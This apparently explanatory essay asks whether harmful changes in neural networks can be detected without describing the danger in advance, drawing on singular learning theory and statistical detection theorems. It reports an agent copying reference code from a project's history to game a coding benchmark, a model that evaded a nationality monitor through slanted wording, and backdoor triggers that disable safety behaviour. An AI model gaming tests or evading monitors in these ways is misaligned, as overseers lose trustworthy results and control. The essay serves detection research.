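# Detecting dangerous changes in a neural network without describing the danger in advance

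## The argument that danger must be described before it can be detected

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by running a training procedure that repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are (the loss) and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. During training, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Researchers can compare checkpoints to find when a network's internal structure changed, sometimes with little change in its overall performance.

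Comparing checkpoints can show when a network changed. Safety researchers also want to use the comparison to catch harmful behaviour as it forms, including behaviour that nobody training the network had thought of. Whether this is possible is disputed. Sceptics argue that the comparison shows only that the network changed, and that someone must describe what danger looks like before a change can be recognised as dangerous.

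### A model that changes midway through training

*Early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a post about monitoring networks as they learn, describes a thought experiment in which developers train a language model as a legal assistant on case law, judicial opinions and commentary. They have filtered out openly racist material, but old sentencing opinions still use different wording for defendants of different races, saying that one "showed remorse" and another "appeared unaffected". Early in training, the model learns the forms of legal argument and the ranking of precedents, which is mostly harmless. Later it learns finer patterns, including the link between wording and race. This may not show up in benchmark scores for a long time.

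Suppose the link forms abruptly, between one checkpoint and the next. A comparatively sharp change in structure or behaviour is a transition. If what the model has learned would slant its sentencing advice, it is a dangerous structure, meaning a learned internal mechanism that would produce seriously harmful behaviour in some situation.

The developers have several ways to look for it. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a chosen property, such as the defendant's race, from the model's activations, which are the numerical values its internal units take on as it reads a text. An evaluation tests behaviour using a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. A circuit is a group of internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the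 same word will follow it again. Once researchers have traced a circuit in one network, they can search for it in other networks and checkpoints.

### The hope behind watching for transitions

The July 2023 research proposal *Towards Developmental Interpretability* came out of a meeting between AI alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning founded by Sumio Watanabe. Its working hypothesis is that enough of a network's structure forms in transitions during training that researchers can understand the finished network by studying those transitions one at a time, much as a biologist follows an embryo's development.

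The main quantity the theory offers to watch is the learning coefficient, λ. Around the current weights is a region of settings whose loss is higher by less than some small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to the power λ. A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost equally well, which the theory treats as a sign of a simpler model. If λ jumps between checkpoints, the network has probably moved to a qualitatively different solution. The proposal includes the conjecture, untested at the time, that most of the sudden changes people see during training are transitions in the theory's strict sense.

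The proposal has a modest safety aim and an ambitious one. The modest aim is to detect when structure changes, trace the change to a subset of the weights and relate it to what the network has already learned, so that people using evaluations and other tools know "when and where to look". The ambitious aim is to intervene before misaligned values or dangerous capabilities form, or to abort training when such a transition appears. A one-line summary of the agenda, *Developmental Interpretability*, also describes the ambitious aim, as tools for "preventing the sudden onset of (dangerous) capabilities". The modest aim doesn't require a notion of danger, but aborting a training run because a dangerous capability is forming does.

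A commenter on the proposal thought the case for focusing on transitions was stronger than the proposal suggested. Between transitions, the commenter argued, a model changes slowly enough that observers can see where it is heading and have time to react. Extrapolation fails at a transition, which makes transitions strategically crucial to detect. This is a good reason to look for transitions first, but it applies only to sudden changes, and the legal assistant could just as well acquire its bias gradually. Advocates of the agenda grant that some dangerous capabilities may arrive gradually, but they start with the sudden ones because nobody can see those coming. A more sceptical reader expected the behaviours that matter to be spread across much of the network and learned either gradually or through a huge number of tiny transitions that blur together.

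The proposal lists several ways it could fail, under the name "Axes of Failure". Important structures might rarely form in transitions. Transitions might also be too frequent to triage, so large that each one involves most of the model, or so isolated from one another that they never add up to an understanding of the whole. The worry about triage is closest to the present dispute, since triage means deciding which changes matter. The list omits the possibility that researchers find a manageable number of transitions and still cannot tell which ones are harmful.

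### The three claims

That possibility is the sceptics' main point. Their case is scattered over papers, posts and comment threads, and no author sets it out whole. The three-part form is a reconstruction:

1. Detecting a change requires choosing what to measure.
2. Calling the change dangerous requires a standard of danger.
3. That standard must be in hand before detection.

The closest published statement of the first claim comes from people who build detectors. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer propose a warning signal, which the post with the legal assistant explains. They choose a monitoring set of fixed inputs and record the loss ℓᵢ on each input i over a window of training steps. They then compute the covariances Cᵢⱼ = Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ), which show which losses rise and fall together. Their signal, the spectral heat capacity, is the variance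 of the eigenvalues of that matrix. If there are four inputs whose losses each have variance 1 and fluctuate independently, the eigenvalues are all 1 and the signal is 0. If the four losses move in lockstep, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the signal is 3. The idea is that a new skill affects many inputs at once, so their losses begin to move together before the skill fully works.

This calculation uses no label of danger, but a person still chose the inputs. If no text in the monitoring set mentions a defendant, the legal assistant's new habit may not change any of the recorded losses. *Early warning signals for capabilities during training* extends the point to every interpretable method of detecting transitions, with the question "how can I tell the model behaviour changed if I cannot observe it". According to the post, a small random sample of inputs is enough for the simple data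 in most published experiments, but stops being enough as models grow.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They compared a language model with a version given extra training to assume that its user is a woman. They used two methods to search the models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts for systematic differences. Both methods showed that the altered model wrote shorter and poorer answers, but neither revealed the assumption, because hardly any of the prompts brought it out.

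Taken literally, the first claim is safe, because only an instrument that measures nothing in particular could refute it. But it is weaker than it looks, because choosing what to measure need not involve describing a danger. Some methods compare weights instead of monitoring inputs, though their designers still decide which weights to compare and how. Whether one generic choice, made without knowing the danger, can catch many kinds of danger is an empirical question. If it can, the claim would lose most of its force.

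*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the second claim, that an unexpected strategy does not imply an unacceptable outcome. Such a strategy may meet both the formal criterion and the designers' intentions, or it may score well by exploiting something the designers left out, and someone has to find out which. In the legal assistant, the transition in which the model learns to rank precedents could easily be larger than the one in which it learns the slanted wording.

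Refuting the second claim would require a property that dangerous changes have and harmless ones lack, defined without mentioning harm. Even then, researchers could confirm that the property is linked to danger only by sorting a sample of changes into dangerous and harmless, and they would need a standard for danger to do that. The claim is close to being true by the definition of "dangerous", and it is hard to see what experiment could overturn it. Experiments can still show how often an unsupervised signal, one computed without labels or descriptions of danger, coincides with harm.

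Only the third claim can be refuted by experiment. One clear case would be enough, in which an unsupervised signal highlights a change that people recognise as harmful only afterwards. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) comes close. It presents a tool that compares the actions of different groups of AI agents and highlights those that are unusually common in one group, which a human reviewer then judges. The researchers ran it on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, stood out for using commands that browse a project's past versions. When the researchers read those commands, they saw that the model was copying the original code from the project's history. Nobody had known of this loophole. When the maintainers closed it, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

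The case concerns the actions of finished agents, not the internals of checkpoints. The researchers already knew of the same trick on another coding benchmark, and they knew that copying the answer is cheating, but they did not need to tell the tool about it. So the third claim is false, at least for agent behaviour, if it means that the detector must contain a description of the specific danger. The case does not refute the weaker claim that somebody must be able to recognise harm when they see it, but that adds very little to the second claim.

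A language model may also fail to recognise misbehaviour after it has happened. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent retrieving the official fix from a project's history, the model judged the action to be routine. It recognised the problem only after reading a report of the exploit. The researchers argue that nobody can count on such judges to catch kinds of misbehaviour they have not been told about, but not that the judges will always be unreliable.

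The third claim is a serious problem for aborting dangerous training automatically, but it hardly affects the aim of telling investigators where to look. An automatic rule that halts training only for dangerous changes must already contain a standard for what counts as dangerous, while a person with a day to study a flagged transition can supply that standard afterwards. Developers could avoid the difficulty by halting at every large transition and waiting for a person to judge it, but training would stop often.

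### How much a description has to say

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a prior description, meaning anything fixed before detection that specifies what the danger looks like. Some descriptions are much more detailed than others.

A known circuit is the fullest description of a danger. Researchers who had traced the components linking race to wording in one legal model could look for the same components in the next. They could not look for circuits that nobody has traced, so finding nothing would be weak evidence of safety. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* makes this point about deception. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but to show that a network contains no deceptive circuit, they would need to know how much of the network they must understand, and nobody can say whether 99% is enough.

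Training a detector on labelled examples requires instances of the danger but no description of its mechanism. Most probes work this way, and Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, object that the examples of anomalous behaviour such classifiers need are "typically unknown and rare in practice". In the discussion of the post *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, one of its authors agreed that a probe for a particular bad behaviour might avoid the deeper problems of defining deception, but added that "even simpler probes require some operationalisation of the target state".

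Evaluations contain about as much description of the danger, in their prompts and scoring rules. A set of paired cases that differ only in the defendant's race would expose the legal assistant, but only if somebody thought to write it. Kempf and colleagues write that evaluations "can only detect what they were designed to measure". The survey *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) counted 33 benchmarks that deal with anticipated behaviours not yet well understood, and two that deal with entirely unforeseen ones.

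One word can name a broad concept. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) is about character traits in language models, such as a tendency to flatter, and how they can shift unexpectedly. Its method needs only a trait's name and a description in ordinary language, from which an automated procedure finds the pattern of activations that goes with the trait. This takes far less work than collecting examples by hand, and it covers more cases.

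People disagree about what falls under broad concepts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and show how hard the definition is to apply. In one of their cases, which resembles the legal assistant, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model got past the monitor by learning to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a deception detector should flag this, because the model might have been planning to conceal something or might simply have acquired a reflex.

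A reference set describes only what is normal. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector that scores how typical an input is of safe behaviour, so in principle it can flag attacks nobody has catalogued. It may also flag unusual but legitimate inputs. An operator who tires of the false alarms may loosen the threshold and then miss real attacks, which is one reason the paper advises against using such a detector alone. Reference sets are a borderline case because they don't describe danger, but somebody had to judge that their contents were safe.

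The size of the change alone is the least informative description of the danger, if it is a description at all. One example is a jump in λ or in the spectral heat capacity. Developers can use either to detect that the legal assistant reorganised internally between two checkpoints, but not to tell whether it gained a better grasp of precedent or a worse attitude to defendants.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

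Claims about all these detectors rest on a few standard error rates. Suppose researchers examine 1,000 transitions, 20 of them dangerous, and a detector flags 65 of the 1,000.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real targets, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall, which statisticians call power, is the share of targets that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real targets, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. Because harmless cases are so much more common than targets, about three in four alarms can be false even when a detector has good recall and a low false positive rate.

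Published results often include only some of these figures. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their method on models with backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that switch off a model's safety behaviour. It flagged 93% to 100% of the outputs produced with a trigger, which is its recall, with a false positive rate below 1%. Its precision would depend on how often users type a trigger.

Many detectors give each case a score and leave the threshold to the user. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises such scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 20 dangerous and 980 harmless transitions in the table make 19,600 pairs of one dangerous and one harmless transition. If the dangerous transition scored higher in 17,640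 of them, the AUROC would be 0.9.

Somebody has to sort the cases into dangerous and harmless to fill in the table's columns, even when the detector uses no such labels. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have the examples of strategic deception they would need to do this with confidence. Zhong and colleagues do not use precision and recall to evaluate their tool, because it does not issue verdicts. They instead count how many actions a reviewer must read before reaching the first confirmed problem, but they still had to write rules for what counted as a problem.

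## What theorems say about detecting an unnamed change

Statisticians were studying how to detect a change without specifying it in advance long before anyone trained a large neural network. Their theory starts from the case in which both the normal state and the change are specified.

A hypothesis test needs a null hypothesis, a precise account of how the data behave when nothing has changed. The tester fixes a false positive rate, often 5%, and then wants as much recall, or power, as possible. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed how to get the most power at a given false positive rate against a single alternative, if the tester can specify that alternative as precisely as the null. Their test divides each possible observation's probability under the alternative by its probability under the null, and flags the observations with the highest ratios.

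The best test therefore depends on the alternative. Take one measurement that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when nothing has changed. If the alternative is a mean of 2, the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags any value above 1.64 and catches 64% of such changes. If the mean shifts to −2 instead, the same test catches about 0.01% of changes, far fewer than the 5% it would catch by flagging cases at random. A tester who doesn't know the direction can flag values beyond 1.96 on either side, which catches 52% of changes in either direction, 12 percentage points fewer than the first test catches when the mean is 2.

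Statisticians use an omnibus test to look for any departure from the null hypothesis, rather than a particular one. Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, tells particle physicists that without a specified alternative nobody can calculate how often a test will miss, so the question of which omnibus test is best is "ill-posed". Popular omnibus tests may have poor power against the alternatives that matter. One of these, Pearson's chi-square test, compares the counts in a set of categories with the counts expected under the null. *On the statistical analysis of grouped data* (2024) identifies families of small departures that, in large samples, this test detects no more often than it gives a false positive when the null is true. According to the paper, scientists may accept missing such departures in return for high power against a few alternatives relevant to their work.

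### How thinly power can spread

A test loses more sensitivity as it tries to cover more directions. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a limit on how many directions one test can cover. In the simplest version, a detector records a large number of independent measurements, each following the bell curve above. A change of size K in one direction shifts the mean of one measurement by K and leaves the others unchanged. These directions are called orthogonal because a shift along one involves no shift along any other.

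Take any test with false positive rate α. Let gᵢ be its largest gain in direction i, meaning the greatest difference between its power and α for shifts of size up to K. Then

g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + … ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1).

The proof treats the test as a random variable that equals 1 when it flags the data and 0 otherwise. Under the null its mean is α, so its variance is α(1 − α). For each direction, Janssen takes the Neyman–Pearson ratio, the probability of the data with the shift divided by their probability without it. For a shift of size K, this ratio has variance exp(K²) − 1 under the null. Averaging the test over shifted data gives the same result as averaging the test times the ratio over unshifted data, so the test's gain in a direction equals the covariance between the test and that direction's ratio. Ratios for orthogonal directions are independent, so the amounts of the test's variance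 they explain cannot add up to more than its total variance. The squared gains, each divided by exp(K²) − 1, therefore add up to at most α(1 − α), which rearranges into the bound.

With α = 0.05 and K = 2, the total is 0.0475 × 53.6, or 2.55. A power of 55% is a gain of 0.5, whose square is 0.25, so no test can reach 55% in more than 10 directions. A test built for one named direction has 64%. If a tester spread the power equally over 1,000 directions, the power in each could be at most about 10%, or twice the false positive rate. The limit loosens very quickly as changes get larger:

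| Size of shift, K | Power of the best test for one named direction | Upper limit on directions in which one test has 55% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | 10 |
| 3 | 91% | 1,539 |
| 4 | 99% | about 1.7 million |

These are upper limits, and ordinary tests fall well short of them. A common omnibus test adds up the squares of the measurements. With ten measurements, it catches only about 21% of shifts of size 2 in any one of them. Large changes are still much easier to detect than subtle ones, even when the designer doesn't know which measurement will shift. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when any of 1,000 measurements lies more than 4.05 from zero, which keeps the false positive rate at 5%. It catches 7% of shifts of size 2, 51% of shifts of size 4 and 84% of shifts of size 5.

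The designer did have to guess that the change would be concentrated in a single measurement. If a shift of total size 4 is spread evenly over all 1,000 measurements, each moves by only 0.13, and the detector catches about 6% of these changes. A test on the average of the measurements would catch 99% of them. The first claim was that detecting a change requires choosing what to measure. The most useful version of it is that every choice favours some directions of change, and for subtle changes it can favour only a few.

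Collecting more data makes any particular change easier to detect, because K measures the size of a change relative to the noise, and noise shrinks as observations accumulate. A change that moves an average by a fifth of a standard deviation has K = 2 with 100 observations and K = 4 with 400. But Janssen showed that the same bound holds at every sample size, so however much data is collected, it still limits the power to detect some smaller changes. The bound also applies to adaptive tests, which use the data to choose where to look. Janssen points out that they too divide a limited total of power among orthogonal directions. He advises finding out which departures a test detects best and deciding where the power should go based on the needs of the experiment. Users of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard omnibus test, may not realise that they have chosen a test that is, roughly speaking,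 most sensitive to a change in the median.

The arithmetic is still a reasonable guide to which changes an unsupervised signal can easily detect, even though losses on different inputs in a real network are neither independent nor bell-shaped. A reorganisation that moves thousands of losses by several times their usual fluctuation should show up on almost any sensible measure. If the legal assistant's link between race and wording changes a few losses slightly, a general-purpose detector will probably miss it, though a test written for that link might catch it.

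### Outliers that score like ordinary inputs

Janssen's limit does not rule out detecting large changes. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved a limit that sounds broader in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. It applies to out-of-distribution detection, the task of deciding whether a single input came from the same source as the training data. They showed that without assumptions about which outliers are relevant, no method can guarantee better results than random guessing, even with a perfect model of the normal data.

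The proof constructs an outlier distribution that the detector cannot distinguish from the original. A detector gives each input a score. Moving probability between inputs that have the same score changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores. At any threshold, the detector then flags inputs from the new distribution as often as inputs from the original, so its recall equals its false positive rate and its AUROC is 0.5. The construction requires only that some inputs share a score, which is nearly always true when a single number summarises a complicated object.

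Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered in a round, bell-shaped cloud, where the density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre. If every point moves onto one diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre, the picture looks completely different, but a detector that scores points by that density gives the same distribution of scores.

Anyone who saw twenty of the moved points together would notice that they lay on a line, but the theorem covers decisions about one input at a time. Developers who compare checkpoints usually have many measurements of each, so the theorem applies to them only loosely. It applies more closely to a detector that reduces each checkpoint to one number, such as the learning coefficient λ.

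The invisible outliers also have to lie among the normal inputs, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the outliers people care about usually do. For example, nobody would ever expect to draw a photograph of a house number from a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, so a perfect model would give it a density of zero and always catch it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the well-known failures of density models on image benchmarks to errors in the models, not to the idea of looking for improbable inputs.

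Where normal inputs and outliers overlap, perfect detection is impossible, and a better model of normal data may be a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues defined normal data as the output of an existing image generator, so they knew the true density exactly, and used photographs of celebrities as outliers. The true density gave an AUROC of 0.96, while a deliberately under-trained model of the same data gave 0.98. This can happen because the best score, as Neyman and Pearson showed, is a ratio of two densities, and the under-trained model's errors happened to push its score closer to that ratio.

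*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that whether an input counts as improbable depends on how someone chose to describe it. For example, if the sides of squares are equally likely to have any length between 0 and 1 metre, no square is more unusual than another when measured by side. When the squares are measured by area, the density is nine times as high at a square with 10-centimetre sides as at one with 90-centimetre sides, so the larger square looks like the anomaly. Yet either measurement can be calculated from the other. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of coordinates can make every density equal or rank the inputs in almost any order. They conclude that density-based detection relies on unstated assumptions, which its users should state. Zhang and colleagues reply that inputs which never occur in normal data still never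 occur after a change of coordinates. The objection therefore applies only to inputs that are rare but possible.

### What a detector has to assume

If designers have to assume something about outliers, it matters how much they have to assume. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study this question using learning theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They consider a family of situations, each with one distribution of normal inputs and one of outliers. An algorithm sees only examples of the normal inputs. Detection is learnable in that family if there is one algorithm whose error, in every situation, approaches that of the best detector it can choose from as the number of examples grows.

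Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable when the family includes every possible situation, because normal inputs and outliers can overlap. Where an input could be either, the best decision depends on how common each is there, and an algorithm that has never seen an outlier cannot learn this.

Ruling out overlap between normal inputs and outliers does not guarantee that a detector can be learned, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) explain why in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the outliers could lie in any of them. An algorithm that accepts only what it has seen will reject most new normal inputs, while one that fills the gaps may accept outliers. Fang and colleagues had proved a version of this for detectors of limited flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri extended it to detectors of any kind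 and disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues.

Detection becomes possible under the modest extra assumption that every outlier lies more than a known distance τ from every normal input. The algorithm can then accept everything within τ of a normal example it has seen, since no outlier can be that close. As examples accumulate, the accepted region covers more of the normal inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that other assumptions also work when normal inputs and outliers do not overlap. One is a known limit on how abruptly the density of either the normal inputs or the outliers can vary. Another is that the normal inputs occupy a region without dents or holes and have a density, so they cannot pile up on the region's edge. In that case, the algorithm can accept everything that lies between its examples.

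These guarantees are limited because the number of examples needed can vary between situations, so a designer may be unable to set it in advance. Knowing a maximum size for the normal region solves this problem for the τ assumption and for limits on abrupt variation, but not for the region without dents.

Fang and colleagues also found an exact condition for detection to be feasible when there are only finitely many possible distributions of normal inputs and the inputs are bounded. For each of these distributions, a single detector must come close to the best possible result both on the normal inputs and on every kind of outlier that might accompany them. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. They consider it an open question whether detection is feasible when outliers closely resemble normal inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri's results on smooth densities partly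 answer that question.

None of these assumptions refers to harm or describes what an outlier looks like. "More than τ away" only specifies where outliers are not. The theorems therefore show that detection always needs an assumption, but not that it needs a description of the target. A given assumption may not hold for neural networks. The legal assistant, for example, learns its slanted wording and its legal style from the same opinions, so a wide gap between its harmful and harmless changes seems unlikely.

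### Swapping harmful and harmless

The theorems so far are about telling the unusual from the usual. The second claim, that calling a change dangerous requires a standard of danger, needs a different argument, which can be short.

Suppose training produces N changes, of which m are harmful, and a signal scores them all without using any information about harm. Swapping the labels of some harmful changes with those of an equal number of harmless ones doesn't alter the network or any measurement, so the scores and the ranking stay the same. The same ranking can therefore have all m harmful changes at the top under one set of labels and at the bottom under another.

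If all ways of choosing m harmful changes out of N are equally likely, each change is harmful with probability m/N. The top k changes ranked by any signal therefore contain k × m/N harmful ones on average. With 10 harmful changes in 1,000, the top 50 contain 0.5 on average, and about 60% of the time they contain none. Precision averages 1%, the base rate, and AUROC averages 0.5.

The same transition can be labeled dangerous or harmless depending on how the model is used. Suppose historians train a model on the legal assistant's data to study how judges wrote about defendants of different races. They want the model to learn the link between race and wording. In a model that advises on sentencing, the transition in which it learns that link is dangerous. The weights and activations could be identical in both models, and so could any signal computed from them.

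A detector may also fail to distinguish changes that do differ internally. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends Zhang and colleagues' construction to two different kinds of outlier that produce the same distribution of scores, so no test on that score alone can tell them apart. Recording several different scores makes such cases harder to construct, but it doesn't help with the two legal models, which have no internal difference to detect.

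An unsupervised signal may still work, because the average gives equal weight to every labelling, including absurd ones, and harm in real networks may well follow a pattern. The same reply applies to *no free lunch* theorems, which concern learning across all possible problems. *A Radon-Nikodým Perspective on Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites one of them for the view that anomaly detection is impossible if nothing restricts the possible distributions, but real problems come with restrictions. If a signal placed 5 of the 10 harmful changes in its top 50, luck would be a poor explanation, since a random ranking does that well about 5 times in 100,000. The signal would have to be measuring something that really correlates with harm. For example, harmful skills might need larger reorganisations than harmless ones, or smaller ones. No theorem can settle which, and testing it still requires a standard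 of harm, so the second claim still holds.

The argument applies only to signals that do not depend on the labels, and a signal can depend on them without anyone noticing. A researcher who tries twenty signals and keeps the one that best identifies known harmful changes has used labels, even if the signal's formula contains none. Removing unsafe examples from a reference set also uses labels, because relabelling would change which examples are removed and so might change the scores.

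### Whether the description has to come first

None of these impossibility results addresses the third claim, that the standard of danger must be available before detection, because none of them deals with timing. They show that detection depends on some assumption about the target. Designers can make such an assumption without describing any danger, and often without noticing. For example, novelty detectors usually flag inputs that are rare in normal data. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) point out in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that this is the Neyman–Pearson test for one alternative, in which novelties are spread evenly over the region where normal inputs occur. It can do very badly when the novelties cluster.

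Blanchard and colleagues also proved a positive result. Suppose a researcher has a sample of normal cases and an unlabelled sample in which a fraction π of the cases are novel. The researcher doesn't know π, which cases are novel or what they look like. The best test for telling novel cases from normal ones is then the same as the best test for telling the unlabelled sample from the normal one, and the researcher has examples from both samples.

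The reason is one line of algebra. Write h₀ for the density of normal cases, h₁ for the density of novel ones and hₓ for the density of the unlabelled mixture. Then

hₓ/h₀ = (1 − π) + π × h₁/h₀.

The ratio on the right, h₁/h₀, is the one Neyman and Pearson would use, but nobody can compute it without examples of novelties. The ratio on the left rises and falls with it, so it puts cases in the same order. Suppose 2% of the unlabelled cases are novel. Where novel cases are 50 times as dense as normal ones, the left-hand ratio is 0.98 + 0.02 × 50, or 1.98, so the unlabelled sample has about twice as many cases there as it would if every case were normal. Where there are no novel cases, the ratio is 0.98.

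Here the researcher doesn't have to name the alternative, because the data supply it. Hodoscope, the tool that exposed the loophole in Commit0, similarly compares groups of agents. The method can be less accurate when novelties are rare. In Blanchard and colleagues' bound, errors in separating the two samples can grow by a factor of 1/π, or 50 in the example, when they carry over to the novelties. The novelty also has to recur, because a single novel case in a region crowded with normal ones looks normal.

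The theorem also assumes that the normal cases in both samples come from the same distribution, which is a problem during training because ordinary learning changes a network's weight updates over time. A developer could build a detector by comparing recent updates with earlier ones, but it would pick up these ordinary changes along with any dangerous ones. Someone would still have to judge which of the new patterns were harmful, though the mathematics doesn't require them to have described the harm before the patterns appeared.

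## Experiments on novelty detection and open-set recognition

The theorems show that a detector must assume something about its targets, but they don't show how much accuracy it loses when the assumption is vague. Most attempts to measure that loss come from image recognition, where researchers can train a network on some kinds of photographs and then test whether a detector flags other kinds.

In novelty detection, a designer fits a model to normal examples and flags whatever fits it badly. Open-set recognition also requires the system to sort the normal examples into known classes. For novelty detection, a wildlife camera only has to separate familiar animals from unfamiliar ones, but open-set recognition would also require it to name the deer, foxes and badgers it knows while labeling a raccoon "unknown". Class labels also help the system reject unknown examples. Geng, Huang and Chen note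 in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) that lumping all the known classes together discards information about how they differ, and that detectors built this way perform poorly.

### Open-space risk

An ordinary classifier cannot output "unknown". *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a classifier that learns a plane separating dogs from frogs and birds. It labels everything on one side of the plane a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so it may well label a raccoon a dog.

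Their remedy is to penalise a recogniser for claiming territory far from known examples, which they call open space. Let f(x) be 1 where the recogniser labels x a dog and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space, and let S be a large ball that contains both the training dogs and the open space labelled "dog". The open-space risk is

R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Open-space risk is the share of the area labelled "dog" that lies far from any known example. If the recogniser labels 50 square units "dog" and 40 of them are open space, the risk is 0.8. Adding a second plane behind the dog examples might reduce the labelled area to 12 square units, 2 of them open, and the risk to 0.17. Scheirer's team built a recogniser with two such planes, positioned to minimise the open-space risk plus a weighted measure of errors on the training examples. Without the error term, a recogniser could keep its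 risk low by recognising almost nothing.

The formula makes an assumption about where raccoons are, even though it doesn't describe them. Scheirer and colleagues have no reason to favour any label in open space, so they apply the principle of indifference, treating all labels as equally likely there and weighting each region by its volume. Blanchard and colleagues found a similar assumption behind ordinary novelty detectors, that novelties are spread evenly. The formula's assumption fails when an unknown class is right beside a known one, because the formula doesn't count the space there as open. Volume also depends on how someone chose to measure the inputs, as in Le Lan and Dinh's example of the squares. Geng and colleagues describe the formula as qualitative, since nobody can measure the unknown classes during training.

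### Distance from normal

Many detectors work on a network's features, usually the activations of its next-to-last layer, instead of on pixels. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of the normal points, relative to how much normal points vary in that direction. If μ is the average and Σ is the matrix of the features' variances and covariances, the squared distance of a point x is

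D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the centre, and none of their coordinates is unusual on its own. But the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is about 4 for (2, 2) and 80 for (2, −2), because normal points almost never have one feature high and the other low. When there are several known classes, the detector measures the distance to each class's average and keeps the smallest.

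After this rescaling, the score is a sum of squares over every direction. It has the same form and weakness as the omnibus test that caught only 21% of moderate shifts in one of ten measurements. A network may have hundreds of directions in which the outliers look normal, and each adds as much noise to the score as a useful direction.

### What a description is worth

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how large this problem is. They used two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their outliers came from the collections ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 categories), Textures, and iNaturalist (wild species).

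For each network and outlier collection, Li's team trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features of both normal and outlier images. They then tested it on images it had not seen. Even the oracle made many mistakes on the harder collections, and the team counts the gap between its AUROC and 1 as error that no detector using those features can remove. Strictly, this holds only for linear detectors, since a more flexible classifier might find a separation that the oracle missed.

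They then used outlier images to help choose the feature directions for the Mahalanobis detector. They pooled these images with normal ones, found the directions in which the features varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC on the outlier collection in question. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis detector and the oracle.

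This gain measures how much a description helps, because the network and the scoring formula stayed the same. The researchers added only a set of example outliers, which they used only to choose directions.

The help didn't transfer to other kinds of images, however. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that suited ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but made detection of textures and wild species considerably worse than using no description of the target. This is roughly what one would expect from Janssen's bound. Two refinements of the Mahalanobis score, which estimate the irrelevant directions from normal images alone, gave the transformers little or no benefit.

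Choosing directions cannot help when the network has not learned the relevant distinction. Li and colleagues trained a small network that sorted airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. Larger networks learn more distinctions, but the number grows slowly with size. Even for the largest network they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, Li and colleagues attribute more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD to indistinguishable features.

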